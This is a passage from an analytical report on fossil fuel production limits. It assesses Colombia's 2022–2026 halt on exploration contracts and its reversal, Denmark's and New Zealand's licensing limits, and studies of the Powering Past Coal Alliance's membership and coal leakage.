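Colombia's oil output in 2025 was slightly higher than in 2021, the last full year before Petro took office. It rose in 2022 and 2023 and then slipped. S&P Global reported that it was 762,000 barrels a day in April 2026. Oil reserves fell by less than 3% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025.

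Gas did much worse, with annual sales of Colombian gas falling by 26% and proven reserves by 39% between 2022 and 2025. Colombia had imported liquefied gas for power stations since 2016, and in December 2024 it began importing gas for homes and factories too. Imported gas costs more, and in early 2025 Vanti, which supplies Bogotá, announced price rises of up to 36%.

Exploration was also weak in 2025. Companies drilled 33 exploration wells, two short of ANH's target, and ran about 740 kilometres of seismic surveys, against a target of 1,000. They had drilled roughly 130 wells in 2012, when oil cost more than $100 a barrel, but only about 20 in 2016, after the price collapsed.

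Ecopetrol, which is about 88% state-owned, made a record profit of 33.4 trillion pesos in 2022 and a profit of 14.9 trillion in 2024. In June 2025, the rating agencies S&P and Moody's lowered Colombia's credit rating.

### How much of this did the halt cause?

The halt cannot have caused the long decline in Colombia's oil output. Output fell by about 268,000 barrels a day between 2015 and 2021, before the halt, which is more than the net loss between 2015 and 2025. The pandemic and road blockades held output down in 2021, which makes later years look better by comparison. But new contracts could not have raised output by 2025, because an onshore project takes about six years.

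The same delay rules out the contract halt as a direct cause of the gas shortage. A gas field licensed in late 2022 would not have been supplying homes two years later. Even Sirius, which companies had already found, will not produce until 2029 or 2030. ANH's *Informe de Recursos y Reservas IRR 2025* (2026) attributes the shortage to the age of the main gas fields. Engineers lowered the estimates of recoverable gas in those fields four years in a row. New discoveries added about 42 billion cubic feet of gas a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 34 billion a year from 2019 to 2022, but companies sold far more than they found.

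Oil discoveries added about 11 million barrels a year from 2019 to 2022 and 3 million a year from 2023 to 2025, a difference equal to about 11 days of output. Since the end of 2018, discoveries have provided less than 3% of the oil added to Colombia's reserves, and nearly all the rest has come from better recovery and revised estimates at known fields, as was already the case before the halt.

Other changes can explain much of the damage to profits and public finances. The benchmark price of Brent crude averaged about $100 a barrel in 2022, $80 in 2024 and $69 in 2025, a fall that alone would have cut Ecopetrol's profit sharply. S&P and Fitch, another rating agency, had taken away Colombia's investment-grade rating in 2021, under Petro's predecessor. The 2025 downgrades had more to do with large budget deficits than with oil contracts.

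Colombia also raised taxes on oil companies. A reform in December 2022 added a surcharge that could lift their corporate tax rate from 35% to as much as 50% when prices were high. The reform also stopped companies from deducting royalties before tax, until the Constitutional Court struck down that part in 2023. These changes applied to existing fields, so they could discourage drilling immediately.

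The halt could still have done harm by making investors nervous about their existing contracts. S&P Global quoted Silvia Ardila of the advisory firm Speyside as saying Petro had worked to convince communities "that companies were the enemy". GeoPark, an oil company based in Colombia, bought two blocks in Argentina's Vaca Muerta shale region in 2025, partly because of the political mood at home. It hopes to produce the equivalent of 20,000 barrels of oil a day there by 2028.

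Andrés Felipe Calderón Sánchez of the consultancy Welligence told S&P Global that Colombia had plenty of older contracts that companies had not fully developed because they were reluctant to commit. That suggests a lack of contracts was not the main obstacle to drilling. Armed groups, slow permits, higher taxes and a hostile government could all have made companies reluctant. The tax reform and the halt began within months of each other, so national figures cannot show how much each affected investment.

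### What the government and the industry made of the figures

Petro's government saw the figures as proof that Colombia could manage without new contracts. Andrés Camacho, who succeeded Vélez as energy minister, said more contracts "do not guarantee more reserves". In June 2026 the ministry and ANH announced that companies had replaced 94 of every 100 barrels they produced in 2025. They also said oil reserves would last 7.4 years at current output, up from 7.2, while gas reserves would still last 5.9 years (Radio Santa Fe's *Reservas de petróleo aumentaron a 7,4 años* (2026)).

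Years of supply is a poor measure of success because it rises when production falls. Oil reserves fell by 15 million barrels in 2025. At 2024 output levels, oil reserves would have lasted 7.1 years and gas reserves 4.9 years. The government presented the gas figures as stable, but reserves had fallen and sales had fallen almost as fast.

The government also pointed to oil and gas royalties, which totaled 29.6 trillion pesos (roughly $7 billion) between August 2022 and December 2025, an average of 0.74 trillion a month. ANH's *Comunicado de prensa IRR 2024* (2025) put the average at 0.5 trillion for a comparable period under the previous government, but that period included 2020, when Brent averaged $42 a barrel. The comparison shows that royalties continued after the halt, but there was no reason to expect the halt to stop them so soon.

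A stronger argument for the government was that companies had already found oil they had not developed. On an optimistic estimate, existing discoveries hold a further 2.4 billion barrels that are not yet commercial, which is more than the country's proven reserves. Environmental and social issues, such as permits and talks with local communities, hold back 56% of those barrels. Resolving these issues could produce oil sooner than signing new contracts.

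Industry groups and the new government focused mainly on gas. Radio Santa Fe reported, on the same day as it carried the government's figures, that the gas association Naturgas was urging faster exploration and production because reserves were falling. In November 2026 the new environment minister, Fabio Arjona, blamed Petro's restrictions on gas development for shortages that had pushed some factories onto dirtier fuels, according to PBS News. The shortages were real, but if Petro's restrictions caused them, it was through something other than the missing contracts, such as slow permits for existing projects. The halt would be a more plausible cause of shortages in the 2030s, when fields licensed between 2022 and 2026 might have been producing.

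### Who opposed the halt

*Exploring opposition to Colombia's pledge* (Edwards, 2026) examined how five national publications covered the halt between August 2022 and December 2024. It sorted the objections in the 20 articles it found using a typology of "discourses of climate delay", meaning arguments that accept climate change but stress the costs of acting or favour weaker measures. Politicians and industry lobbyists used these arguments widely. The former president Iván Duque called the pledge "economic and social suicide", and Senator José David Name Cardozo argued that natural gas was the key fuel for the energy transition and needed new contracts.

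Edwards concluded that four of the publications generally favoured fossil fuels, while El Espectador was more balanced, and that none of the 20 articles cited technical information to support the opponents' claims. He argued that although the coverage did not force the government to abandon the pledge, it made the pledge politically toxic. Camacho, for example, played it down.

Twenty articles are a small sample, and calling an argument a delay discourse does not make it wrong. Edwards acknowledges that such arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. A country that earns a third of its export income from oil and gas has good reason to ask what will replace that income. Petro answered that tourism and clean energy could fill the gap "in the short term", which Edwards found overly optimistic.

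Opposition also came from inside Petro's cabinet, where Ocampo and others worried that Colombia needed oil exports to keep its economy stable. Because Ocampo was a respected economist and a member of the government, his doubts probably carried more weight with investors than Duque's attacks.

Sources differ on public opinion. *Climate Obstruction Across the Global South* (2025) describes most Colombians as supporting strict climate measures and a move to renewable energy, while elites, some of them within the government, defend oil and gas. Michigan Public reported that Petro's energy policies were unpopular with many Colombians. Both accounts can be true, since a voter can welcome solar panels and still fear losing oil revenue. Ana Carolina González Espinosa of the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a nonprofit, said the government talked too much about climate and too little about benefits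 to Colombians.

The government had an economic argument for the halt. Colombian oil is relatively expensive to produce, so the country is likely to lose sales early if world demand shrinks. The World Bank expects demand for Colombian oil to drop sharply from 2030. A study by the insurance broker WTW and the Universidad de los Andes estimated that moving too slowly could cost Colombia $88 billion in output by 2050, equal to 27% of its 2019 GDP.

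This argument weakens the halt as a signal to other countries. If Petro's ministers believed that new oil fields would soon be worth little, they were giving up something they did not value highly, and a producer whose oil is cheaper to extract would have no reason to copy them. To show other countries that the halt was a sacrifice, the government would have had to emphasize the losses that worried Colombian voters.

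### What Colombia gained abroad

The halt gave Colombia a prominent place in climate diplomacy. In 2023 it joined the bloc of countries seeking a fossil fuel treaty, as well as the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose members aim to phase out production, and the Powering Past Coal Alliance, which concerns coal-fired power. Its environment minister, Susana Muhamad, led the UN biodiversity summit in 2024. At the COP30 climate summit in 2025, Vélez, by then environment minister, led calls for a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels. Governments could not agree on one, but Brazil, which chaired the summit, promised a voluntary version.

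Colombia's largest diplomatic achievement was the conference it held with the Netherlands in Santa Marta in late April 2026. The 57 countries that took part represent about a third of the world economy, according to Dunne (2026), in *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world's fossil-fuel transition*. Officials described the event as "refreshing" and "groundbreaking". The two hosts wrote a report on its lessons and gave it to Brazil for the voluntary roadmap. But the conference was not a negotiation, so it did not oblige any country to cut fossil fuel production.

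The halt probably helped, because a government that was still awarding new exploration contracts would have had trouble hosting such a meeting credibly. Colombia gained less financially. In October 2024 the government launched a plan that aimed to attract $40 billion for renewable energy, nature tourism, sustainable farming and other green projects. Three months later, Edwards noted that Colombia still lacked a clear plan for replacing its fossil fuel exports.

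No major producer followed Colombia's example, and Dunne found few that had shown the same commitment. Denmark and New Zealand had already restricted new licences when Petro took office. Brazil approved exploratory drilling near the mouth of the Amazon in October 2025, weeks before it hosted COP30, and Guyana and Argentina were expanding production. GeoPark's move to Vaca Muerta is a small example of how investment can shift abroad when a country discourages it.

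### The reversal

Abelardo de la Espriella, a right-wing lawyer and businessman who promised to revive oil and gas, won the presidential runoff on 21 June 2026. Argus Media's *Oil, gas backer set to win Colombia's presidency* (2026) gives a preliminary count of 49.66% for him and 48.7% for Iván Cepeda, an ally of Petro. About 250,000 votes separated them, so any issue that made 125,000 people switch sides could have changed the result. De la Espriella also campaigned on crime, promising more security forces and ten large prisons, and US president Donald Trump backed him. The result therefore does not show how many voters supported or opposed the halt.

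De la Espriella took office on 7 August and promised in his inauguration speech to expand exploration and apply "the strictest technical and environmental standards" to fracking (Grattan 2026, *Colombia's new president signals energy policy shift, backs oil and gas*). On 25 September, at the swearing-in of Ecopetrol's new president, Joaquín Gutiérrez, he announced that the government was reopening exploration and would again sign new contracts, including for fracking. Gutiérrez had managed de la Espriella's election campaign and had never worked in oil or gas. MercoPress pointed out that the announcement did not itself change any rules.

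ANH took the first formal step on 2 October, when it issued Resolution 0614. According to Villamizar's *ANH reserva 19,8 millones de hectáreas para futura exploración de hidrocarburos* (2026), the resolution set aside 19,877,134 hectares for possible exploration. Almost half of the area is at sea. GDA's *Para reabrir búsqueda de crudo y gas reservan 19 millones de hectáreas* (2026) explains that the resolution allows ANH to study the areas and decide how to offer them to companies. It awards no contracts and does not establish that the area holds oil or gas worth extracting.

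On 4 November ANH's president, Ernesto Forero, presented a strategy to reactivate contracts and speed up oil and gas projects (Becerra Silva 2026, *ANH anunció estrategia para reactivar contratos*). Less than two weeks later, during COP31, Ireland confirmed that Colombia had left the Santa Marta coalition, whose first conference it had hosted seven months earlier. By early December there were no reports that the government had signed a new exploration contract.

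De la Espriella can restart ordinary contracting on his own authority, because the halt was never a law. Dorian Kantor, a political scientist quoted in S&P Global's *De la Espriella's victory in Colombia could accelerate energy projects* (2026), said that the president would need Congress to approve the tax and royalty incentives that would make new exploration attractive. Kantor also thought that the constitution and the courts prevent the president from allowing fracking or removing environmental licensing or communities' right to consultation. Perozo (2026) observed in *Colombia’s new president wants to revive oil and gas sector* that security and budget problems also remain.

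Even if companies sign new onshore contracts in 2027, they might not begin commercial production until around 2033, three years after De la Espriella's term ends. Activity under older contracts could recover much sooner.

### What observers could learn from the halt

Petro's government held to the policy for four years despite hostile press coverage and doubts within the cabinet. If it had wanted only praise from abroad, it could have endorsed the treaty and kept signing contracts, as Pakistan did. Observers therefore had good reason to think Petro was sincere, even though most of the financial cost lay in the future.

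Observers had much less reason to expect Colombia to keep the policy. In January 2025, more than a year before the election, Edwards predicted that the next government would probably abandon the pledge. He quoted González Espinosa, who expected no more than a "de facto moratorium on fossil fuel licensing for four years". The type shift problem was unusually visible here, because observers knew the election date and could see that the next president would be free to change course.

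The halt also cost Colombia less because it was easy to reverse. If money could earn 8% a year, delaying a project worth $1 billion by four years would cost about $265 million, while cancelling it would cost the full $1 billion. An oil company or foreign government that expected the halt to end in 2026 would therefore have estimated its cost at roughly a quarter of that of a permanent ban.

A law could have made the commitment last longer, because a new president would have needed Congress to repeal it. But Petro could not even get a vote on banning fracking, which was not yet used commercially in Colombia. Compensation clauses or foreign payments tied to a lasting ban might also have made reversal more expensive. Petro's government secured neither, and the fossil fuel treaty had no text that could bind the next government.

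Colombia went four years without new exploration contracts and still produced about as much oil as before. Because it did not have to replace income from closed wells, its experience is only a partial guide for other producers. Replacing that income is the harder part of a phase-out, and the treaty would require it.

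## Denmark and New Zealand, two other producers that stopped licensing

Denmark and New Zealand wrote their limits on new oil and gas licences into law, which Colombia never did. New Zealand's parliament repealed its ban in 2025, less than seven years after passing it. Denmark's limits remain in force, but its government is considering whether to let companies keep pumping for eight years after their current licences end.

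### Denmark's 2020 agreement

On 3 December 2020, six Danish parties agreed to end oil and gas extraction in the North Sea by 2050. They also cancelled the eighth licensing round, in which companies could bid for new areas, and all later rounds. Denmark was then the European Union's largest oil producer. The Danish Ministry of Climate, Energy and Utilities' *Denmark introduces cutoff date of 2050 for oil and gas extraction* (2020) called it the biggest producer in the world to have set a final date. Climate minister Dan Jørgensen argued that a country as small as Denmark could make a real difference to global emissions only by setting an example.

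The governing Social Democrats signed the deal with the Socialist People's Party, the centrist Social Liberals, and three parties on the right: Venstre, the Conservatives and the Danish People's Party. The six held 145 of the 179 seats in parliament, based on the list in the committee report on the resulting bill, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om anvendelse af* (2021). By convention, each party to a Danish agreement of this kind can veto changes to it, and a party that wants to leave must say so before an election.

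Parliament passed the bill a year after the deal. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om anvendelse af Danmarks undergrund* (2021) forbids the state to grant or extend any licence beyond 31 December 2050. It abolishes licensing rounds but keeps two smaller procedures. In a "mini-round", a company applies for an area and the state then invites rival bids. In the other, a company applies for a block next to one it already holds. Denmark can therefore still issue new licences, as long as they end by the close of 2050.

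The left-wing Red-Green Alliance tried and failed to remove both procedures. In *Clear framework for future oil and gas production in Denmark* (2020), the state oil company, Nordsøfonden, welcomed the opportunities that the procedures left open. In 2024 Greenpeace accused the government of duplicity over North Sea oil. Folketinget's *KEF Alm.del* records that a parliamentary committee then asked ministers whether they had pressed companies to seek new licences.

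### What Denmark expected to lose

The government expected the agreement to cost the state about 13.25 billion kroner, or roughly $2 billion, by 2050. The estimate comes from *Fremtiden for olie- og gasindvinding i Nordøen* (2020), a set of slides by the climate ministry (Klima-, Energi- og Forsyningsministeriet), which assumed that the deal would reduce future output by 9 to 15%. The ministry forecast 87.6 billion kroner in remaining North Sea revenue for the state, so the expected loss was about 15% of that. The state had earned about 541 billion kroner since 1972.

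Denmark had already extracted most of its oil. Output peaked at 390,000 barrels a day in 2004, according to OE Digital's *Denmark Swings to Net Oil Importer as North Sea Production Dips*, and was about 75,000 in 2025. The Danish Energy Agency's *Ressourceopgørelse og prognose* (2025) reports that Denmark had produced 462 million cubic metres of oil by the end of 2024. It forecasts at most 84 million more by 2050, even with new discoveries and better technology. On those figures, Denmark has already extracted about 85% of the oil it could produce by 2050.

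Companies were also losing interest. The Irish Times reported in *Denmark to end oil and gas hunt in North Sea in 2050* that the French company Total, now TotalEnergies, withdrew from the eighth licensing round in October 2020, leaving one applicant. The round had nearly failed by the time the parties cancelled it two months later. The 2050 end date was also less strict than it sounded, since the Energy Agency's 2017 forecast ran only to 2047, when the last production licence expired, according to Business Recorder (2017).

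The agreement has still had some effect. Each year the agency makes a 15% cut to its estimate of the oil and gas that new technology could recover, partly because the 2050 deadline gives companies less reason to invest in that technology. Other producers may replace most of the lost output, since Denmark's climate council estimated that for each tonne of emissions avoided through lower Danish production, foreign oil and gas would add 0.65 to 0.95 tonnes.

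### The licences that end in 2042

Denmark now faces a more expensive decision. The licences under which TotalEnergies operates in the North Sea run until 2042, and the company wants to extend them to 2050, which the 2020 agreement allows. In February 2026 the government said it would investigate an extension. Lars Aagaard, then climate minister, told Argus Media that this was "not for Denmark's sake, but for Europe's".

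The parties behind the agreement disagreed about the idea. According to doi.dk's *The government's expanded oil and gas hunt in the North Sea divides* (2026), the Conservatives supported an investigation because Europe needed gas, while the Social Liberals' climate spokesperson, Samira Nawa, called an extension "completely unacceptable". After an election, Nawa became climate minister in a coalition with the Social Democrats and the Moderates, which both still wanted to investigate an extension. B.T.'s *"Den grønneste regering" er åben for mere gas fra Nordsøen* (2026) reported that by July the new government was open to one. The government had still not decided in mid-November.

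Nordsøfonden calculates that extending the licences would bring the state an extra 26 to 48 billion kroner, according to B.T.'s *Nordsøfonden ser milliardgevinst ved længere olie- og gaslicenser* (2026). TotalEnergies puts the gain at 30 to 50 billion. Nawa has suggested that the state could lose money, because it would have to pay to offset the extra emissions. The ministry has estimated those emissions at almost 6 million tonnes, while TotalEnergies estimates 1.4 or 2.1 million, depending on the scenario. The company assumes that one large field will close in 2040 and that it will take steps to cut emissions, which it is not obliged to do.

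Even the lowest revenue estimate is about twice what the ministry expected the whole 2020 agreement to cost. The comparison is rough because the figures use different price forecasts, but refusing the extension would probably be a larger sacrifice than anything Denmark has done so far, and so a more costly signal.

At COP31, Nawa presented Denmark's plans for phasing out fossil fuels, hoping to inspire other countries. According to B.T.'s *Danmark får kritik for at undergrave position som foregangsland* (2026), John Nordbo of the aid organisation Care replied that Denmark was undermining its chance to lead by not ruling out the extension. Politiken's *Ny rapport* (2026) describes a study by the research institute Climate Analytics, which concluded that rich producers such as Denmark should stop by the early 2040s. Letting the licences expire would roughly meet that deadline.

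### New Zealand's 2018 ban

A Labour-led government under Jacinda Ardern introduced New Zealand's ban. It limited new exploration permits to onshore Taranaki, the North Island region where most of the industry is based. Companies kept their existing permits. According to Offshore Technology, there were 31 exploration permits, 22 of them offshore, and the industry accounted for about 1% of the economy and 11,000 jobs.

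Parliament approved the ban in November 2018 by 63 votes to 57. Labour, the Greens and New Zealand First voted for it, and National and ACT, the two parties of the right, voted against. The Green Party called it "an essential first step" in winding down offshore exploration.

Officials at the business ministry estimated that the ban would cost the state about NZ$7.9 billion between 2027 and 2050, an average of about NZ$330 million a year. That yearly average is roughly 0.4% of the tax the government collected in 2018. The industry's lobby group also warned of "billions" in lost revenue. Nobody could be precise, because the ban applied to oil and gas that companies had not yet found.

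### Did the ban cause the gas shortage?

New Zealand ran short of gas in 2024. Output from its ageing fields fell faster than expected, and a dry winter left hydroelectric lakes low just when power stations needed more fuel. Wholesale electricity prices rose so high in August that Methanex, the country's largest gas user, stopped making methanol and sold its gas to power companies.

Climate minister Simon Watts, whose government later repealed the ban, told parliament that the ban had sent "a chilling message to the investment community" and led directly to the supply constraints, according to RNZ's *Government's repeal of 2018 oil and gas exploration ban passes final reading* (2025). The trade publisher PE Media Network wrote that the ban and related policies had a "profoundly negative impact" on the industry and on energy security. Environmental groups disagreed, and WWF-New Zealand's *‘Deranged’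 return to offshore oil exploration ignores science* argued that bringing exploration back made neither economic nor environmental sense.

Like Colombia's halt, the ban was too recent to have caused a gas shortage by preventing new discoveries. British projects licensed in the past 20 years took nine years on average to start producing, according to industry data in *Drawing the Line and Holding It*, a 2026 analysis by the Canada-based International Institute for Sustainable Development. At that pace, a New Zealand permit issued at the end of 2018 would have produced its first gas around the end of 2027.

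The ban's effect on investors is harder to dismiss, as it was in Colombia. The ban may have discouraged drilling under existing permits, which could have added gas within a few years. But fields were already declining, and companies that did drill often got less gas than they hoped. It is uncertain how much more companies would have drilled without the ban.

### The repeal

National, ACT and New Zealand First formed a coalition in November 2023. National and ACT had promised to end the ban. New Zealand First had voted for the ban in 2018, but one of its ministers, Shane Jones, led the effort to repeal it. Parliament passed the repeal on 31 July 2025 by 68 votes to 54, according to e-mc2.gr's *New Zealand government votes to bring back fossil fuel exploration*.

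Besides lifting the ban, the new law changed the purpose of the country's minerals law from "manage" to "promote" exploration and mining, according to MBIE's *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025*. It also let ministers decide which former permit holders must pay to clean up old fields. The government separately set aside NZ$200 million to invest in new gas fields, which suggests it doubted that lifting the ban would attract enough private money.

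Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori (the Māori Party) promised to restore the ban if they won power. RNZ's *Coalition parties call for opposition not to re-ban oil and gas exploration* (2025) noted that this promise could keep companies away even after the ban's repeal. New Zealand votes every three years, so a company that needed nine years to bring a field into production would face about three elections before it sold any gas.

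### How often governments reverse their limits

New Zealand's repeal is one of many. IISD's 2026 database lists 58 active limits on fossil fuel production, in 25 countries and 27 states, provinces or regions, and 15 that governments have rolled back or repealed, some more than once. If none of the 15 is active again, governments have undone about one limit in five.

It is hard to tell from these counts how much oil and gas stays in the ground. A fracking ban in one province and a national halt to licensing each count as one limit. Most of the measures restrict future expansion and leave existing output alone. Many cover deep water, earthquake zones or fragile ecosystems, where extraction is expensive and profits are uncertain. The countries with national limits also tend to be small producers. When France decided in 2017 to end production by 2040, it was pumping about 16,000 barrels a day,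 and its oil and gas met only around 1% of its consumption.

The legal form of a halt also affects how easily it can be reversed. IISD found that several repeals were procedurally easy, and it advises governments to use decrees, agreements or regulations instead of "simple policy statements". Opponents of a repeal can also defend a formal rule in court. In the United States, lawsuits over the Trump administration's rollbacks have stopped or delayed new investment in exploration. Colombia's halt rested on policy statements, so its supporters had much less to defend in court.

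### Norway's support for a roadmap

Norway has backed international plans to move away from fossil fuels while expanding its search for them. The International Bar Association reported that Norway was among more than 80 countries that called for a roadmap for this move at COP30 in November 2025. Six months later, Norway offered companies 70 new blocks to explore, 38 of them in the Barents Sea, according to ARY News' *Norway offers up to 70 new oil and gas drilling permits* (2026). It also approved the reopening of three gas fields that had closed in 1998. Norwegian oil output in 2025 was the highest since 2009, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *High production and increase in petroleum resources* (2026).

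Like Timor-Leste, Norway can want a collective phase-out without offering to go first. The roadmap would not have obliged it to cancel any licences, so Norway gave up no more by supporting it than a country without oil did. Norway has far more to lose than Denmark if it ever stops. Its government earned more than $50 billion from petroleum in 2024, while Denmark's earned less than $1 billion in 2019.

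Norway has shown restraint in one place, the waters around the Lofoten Islands, where successive governments have kept oil companies out since 2001. Officials estimated in 2010 that this area and neighbouring waters might hold about 1.3 billion barrels of oil and gas. There is no permanent ban, and the protection depends mainly on deals that parties have renewed from one parliament to the next.

### Why some limits last

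A law slows a reversal but cannot prevent one. New Zealand's coalition needed 20 months to repeal the ban, while Colombia's new president announced a reversal within seven weeks. Lofoten has stayed closed for 25 years without a permanent law because enough parties kept insisting on the closure.

Broad political support probably did more to protect Denmark's limits. New Zealand's ban passed by six votes, so the nine members of New Zealand First could decide the outcome, and the party later switched sides. In Denmark, the Social Democrats and Venstre, which between them had led every government for decades, both signed the agreement, so neither could easily campaign against it afterwards. The broad deal also required concessions, since it left room for mini-rounds and set an end date 30 years away.

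Declining fields can help or hurt a ban on new licences. Denmark had little left to give up because its fields were declining. New Zealand's fields were also declining, but the decline led to shortages, and the ban was easy to blame. Denmark could import gas by pipeline while its largest gas field was closed for rebuilding between 2019 and 2024, whereas New Zealand had no pipeline to another country and no terminal for importing liquefied gas.

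Limits that cost less do seem to last longer. Denmark's limit survived, with an expected loss of about 0.6% of one year's national income, while New Zealand's, with an expected loss of about 2.6%, did not. Two countries cannot establish a pattern, but IISD's finding that many limits cover places where drilling is expensive also suggests one. A limit that has lasted for decades may therefore be weak evidence that a government gave up much.

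Lofoten is a partial exception, since its oil could be worth a great deal. But a limit is easier to keep when some voters would lose money if it ended, and Lofoten has some of the world's richest cod fisheries. Fishing communities there have fought to keep drilling out. Belize, which banned offshore oil in 2017 to protect its barrier reef, earned about three times as much from tourism as from its small oil output. Even in Denmark, Venstre made its support depend on new green jobs around the oil port of Esbjerg.

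## Who joins the Powering Past Coal Alliance and what it changes

The Powering Past Coal Alliance is a group of governments and companies that promise to stop using coal for electricity. Canada and the United Kingdom launched it in November 2017 with 27 founding governments. It now has 65 national governments, 52 states, provinces and cities, and 66 businesses and financial institutions, according to the alliance's *The global hub for coal to clean transitions*.

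Researchers can measure the effect of this pledge better than that of most pledges, because databases record the size and age of coal plants around the world. They can estimate when a plant would have closed without the pledge and compare that with the pledged date, which they cannot do for undiscovered oil.

### What members promise

The Powering Past Coal Alliance's *PPCA Declaration* (2017) commits member governments to phasing out "unabated" coal plants, which do not capture their carbon dioxide, and to allowing no new ones. Members also promise to restrict finance for such plants. The declaration gives 2030 as the latest phase-out date for the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 2040 for everyone else. It is not legally binding. Since September 2019, a national government has been able to join while it is still working out its plans.

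The declaration sets no limits on mining coal, exporting it or burning it in steelworks. Keating reported in *'Not fit for purpose'* that campaigners called the alliance a "smokescreen", partly because Britain, its co-chair, was considering a new coal mine in Cumbria. The mine would have supplied steelmakers, so opening it would not have broken the pledge. The pledge also leaves out oil and gas. Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Norway and the United Arab Emirates are members and could gain if other countries replaced coal with gas.

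Colombia joined in September 2023. The alliance described this as "a landmark moment" because Colombia was the world's sixth-largest coal exporter (Powering Past Coal Alliance, 2023). But Enerdata's *Colombia and Panama pledge to phase out of coal-fired power generation* notes that the pledge did not cover coal production. Coal supplied 4% of Colombia's electricity in 2022, or 3.7 terawatt-hours. Generating that much would take roughly 1.5 million tonnes of coal. Colombia exported 56 million tonnes that year, about 37 times as much.

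Colombia promised to stop developing new unabated coal power plants, phase out its existing ones, and develop a plan for this with the alliance. By May 2024 it had still not announced a closing date, according to the International Energy Agency's *PPCA*. Colombia therefore gave up much less with this pledge than with its halt on new oil and gas exploration contracts.

### Who joins

*Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) was the first systematic study of the membership. The alliance then had 30 national members, half of which had no coal plants. Five of the countries without plants (Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Niue, Tuvalu and Vanuatu) later endorsed the fossil fuel treaty. The alliance's page for the Marshall Islands lists the country's phase-out date as "Coal free".

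Of the 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal, 14 were members. Jewell and colleagues compared these 14 with the other 55. The members relied less on coal for electricity, mined less of it per person and imported more of what they burned. They were also richer and scored higher on an index of government transparency and freedom from corruption and undue influence.

Members' plants were older too, with a median age of 33 years, compared with 12 in China, 14 in India and 8 in Vietnam. Closing an old plant wastes less of its owners' investment. Members also needed fewer new power stations, since their electricity demand grew by an average of 1.5% between 2006 and 2016, while China's grew by 116%.

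Many of these traits occur together, so Jewell and colleagues used a logistic regression, which estimates how each trait changes the odds of membership when the others stay the same. They tested 11 traits, and the simplest model that fitted well used only two, the share of coal in electricity and the government score. Air pollution did not seem to be a motive, since members had cleaner air than other coal users.

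They concluded that a low "entrance fee" may matter more than the benefits of membership, which is a selection effect. A low fee was not enough by itself, because governments also needed the capacity to carry out a phase-out. Fourteen members are too few to estimate the weight of each of the 11 traits precisely, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single coefficient.

The regression also forecast that, of the 18 countries that used the most coal power, only Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia had more than a 5% chance of joining. Spain, Germany and the United States have since joined, but Japan and Australia have not. South Korea joined in November 2025, although the model had put its chance below 5%.

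### How early the plants would close

Jewell and colleagues compared the age at which members' plants would close under the pledges with the age at which plants in the same country had usually retired since 2000. They had both figures for seven countries:

| Country | Pledged closing date | Average age at closing (years) | Usual age at retirement (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2021 | 39 | 40 |
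| Austria | 2022 | 39 | 32 |
| Italy | 2025 | 38 | 48 |
| United Kingdom | 2025 | 53 | 44 |
| Canada | 2030 | 44 | 41 |
| Denmark | 2030 | 44 | 40 |
| Netherlands | 2030 | 21 | 36 |

In four of the seven countries, the average plant would be older than usual when it closed. The Netherlands was the clear exception, because it promised to close three plants that had opened only in 2015. Some newer plants in other countries would also close at a younger age than their country's average, such as Canada's youngest, which would close at 16.

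Jewell and colleagues added up the emissions that plants closing early would otherwise have produced. The total was 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050, over 70% of it from Italy, the Netherlands, Israel and Canada. The world's existing coal plants would emit about 242 billion tonnes over their remaining lives, roughly 150 times as much.

The estimate depends heavily on how long plants would otherwise have run. It falls to 0.1 billion tonnes if they last 20 years and rises to 4.5 billion if they last 60. The main figure also assumes that zero-emission sources replace the coal. If gas replaced it, the saving would be half as large.

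Even 1.6 billion tonnes may be too high an estimate of what the alliance achieved. The figure measures the effect of the pledges compared with the normal retirement of coal plants, but several members had planned to phase out coal before the alliance existed.

### Will the alliance spread?

A small alliance could still matter if it grew. Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2023), in *Coal-exit alliance must confront freeriding sectors to propel Paris-aligned momentum*, simulated this by linking a model of political decisions to REMIND, a model of the world's energy system and economy. The political model gives each country a probability *p* of joining:

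ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x* + β₂*y*

Here *x* is the share of coal in the country's electricity and *y* is its income per person. The researchers estimated the three β values from the countries that had already joined. A higher coal share lowers the probability of joining, and a higher income raises it.

The simulation then runs in stages:

1. REMIND projects each country's coal use under existing policies and the pledges of current members.
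2. The political model calculates which OECD countries would be likely to join by 2025. Those above a chosen cutoff, such as 50%, become members and must end coal power by 2030.
3. REMIND runs again with these closures, which change fuel prices and investment around the world.
4. The political model uses the new results to decide which other countries join by 2045. They must end coal power by 2050.

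In the scenario with a 50% cutoff, the alliance grows to 182 members, including China, that together produced 82% of the world's coal power in 2020. If countries build more coal plants after the COVID-19 pandemic, China stays out and the members' share is only 36%. The estimated chance that every country joins is about 2%.

A 50% cutoff treats a country with a 51% chance as certain to join and one with a 49% chance as certain to stay out, so the 182-member alliance is more a scenario than a forecast. The model has done well among OECD countries. It gave 35 of the 38 at least even odds of joining by 2025, and the alliance's website now lists 34. But this is an easy test, because only six of those 34 joined after April 2022. China is a harder test, and the model places its decision no earlier than 2045.

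### Where the unused coal goes

When members close power stations, demand for coal falls, which lowers its price. Other buyers then use more, an effect called leakage. In the 182-member scenario, the price was 8% lower by 2050. For every 100 units of coal that members stopped burning in power stations, other users burned an extra 54.

Of the 54 units of leakage, about 46 to 49 (85 to 90%) stayed inside member countries, where they went to factories and fuel plants that the pledge does not cover. The other 5 to 8 went to countries outside the alliance.

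After accounting for leakage, even this very large alliance achieved only about 1% of the cut in coal use needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. If the same members gave up coal throughout their economies, with ten extra years for steelmaking, they would achieve about half of that cut. Bi and colleagues therefore recommend covering more sectors before recruiting more countries.

These results depend on a debatable assumption that much of the coal not burned in power stations will be turned into liquid fuel for transport. Power stations burned about 60% of the world's coal in 2015, but in the model's baseline they burn only 16% of the coal used between 2020 and 2100. Few countries make fuel from coal today, and electric cars are reducing the need for liquid fuel. Bi and colleagues argue that the risk is real, but leakage could be much smaller if coal-based fuel never becomes common. They also gave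 countries outside the OECD until 2050, ten years later than the declaration now does.

### The record by 2026

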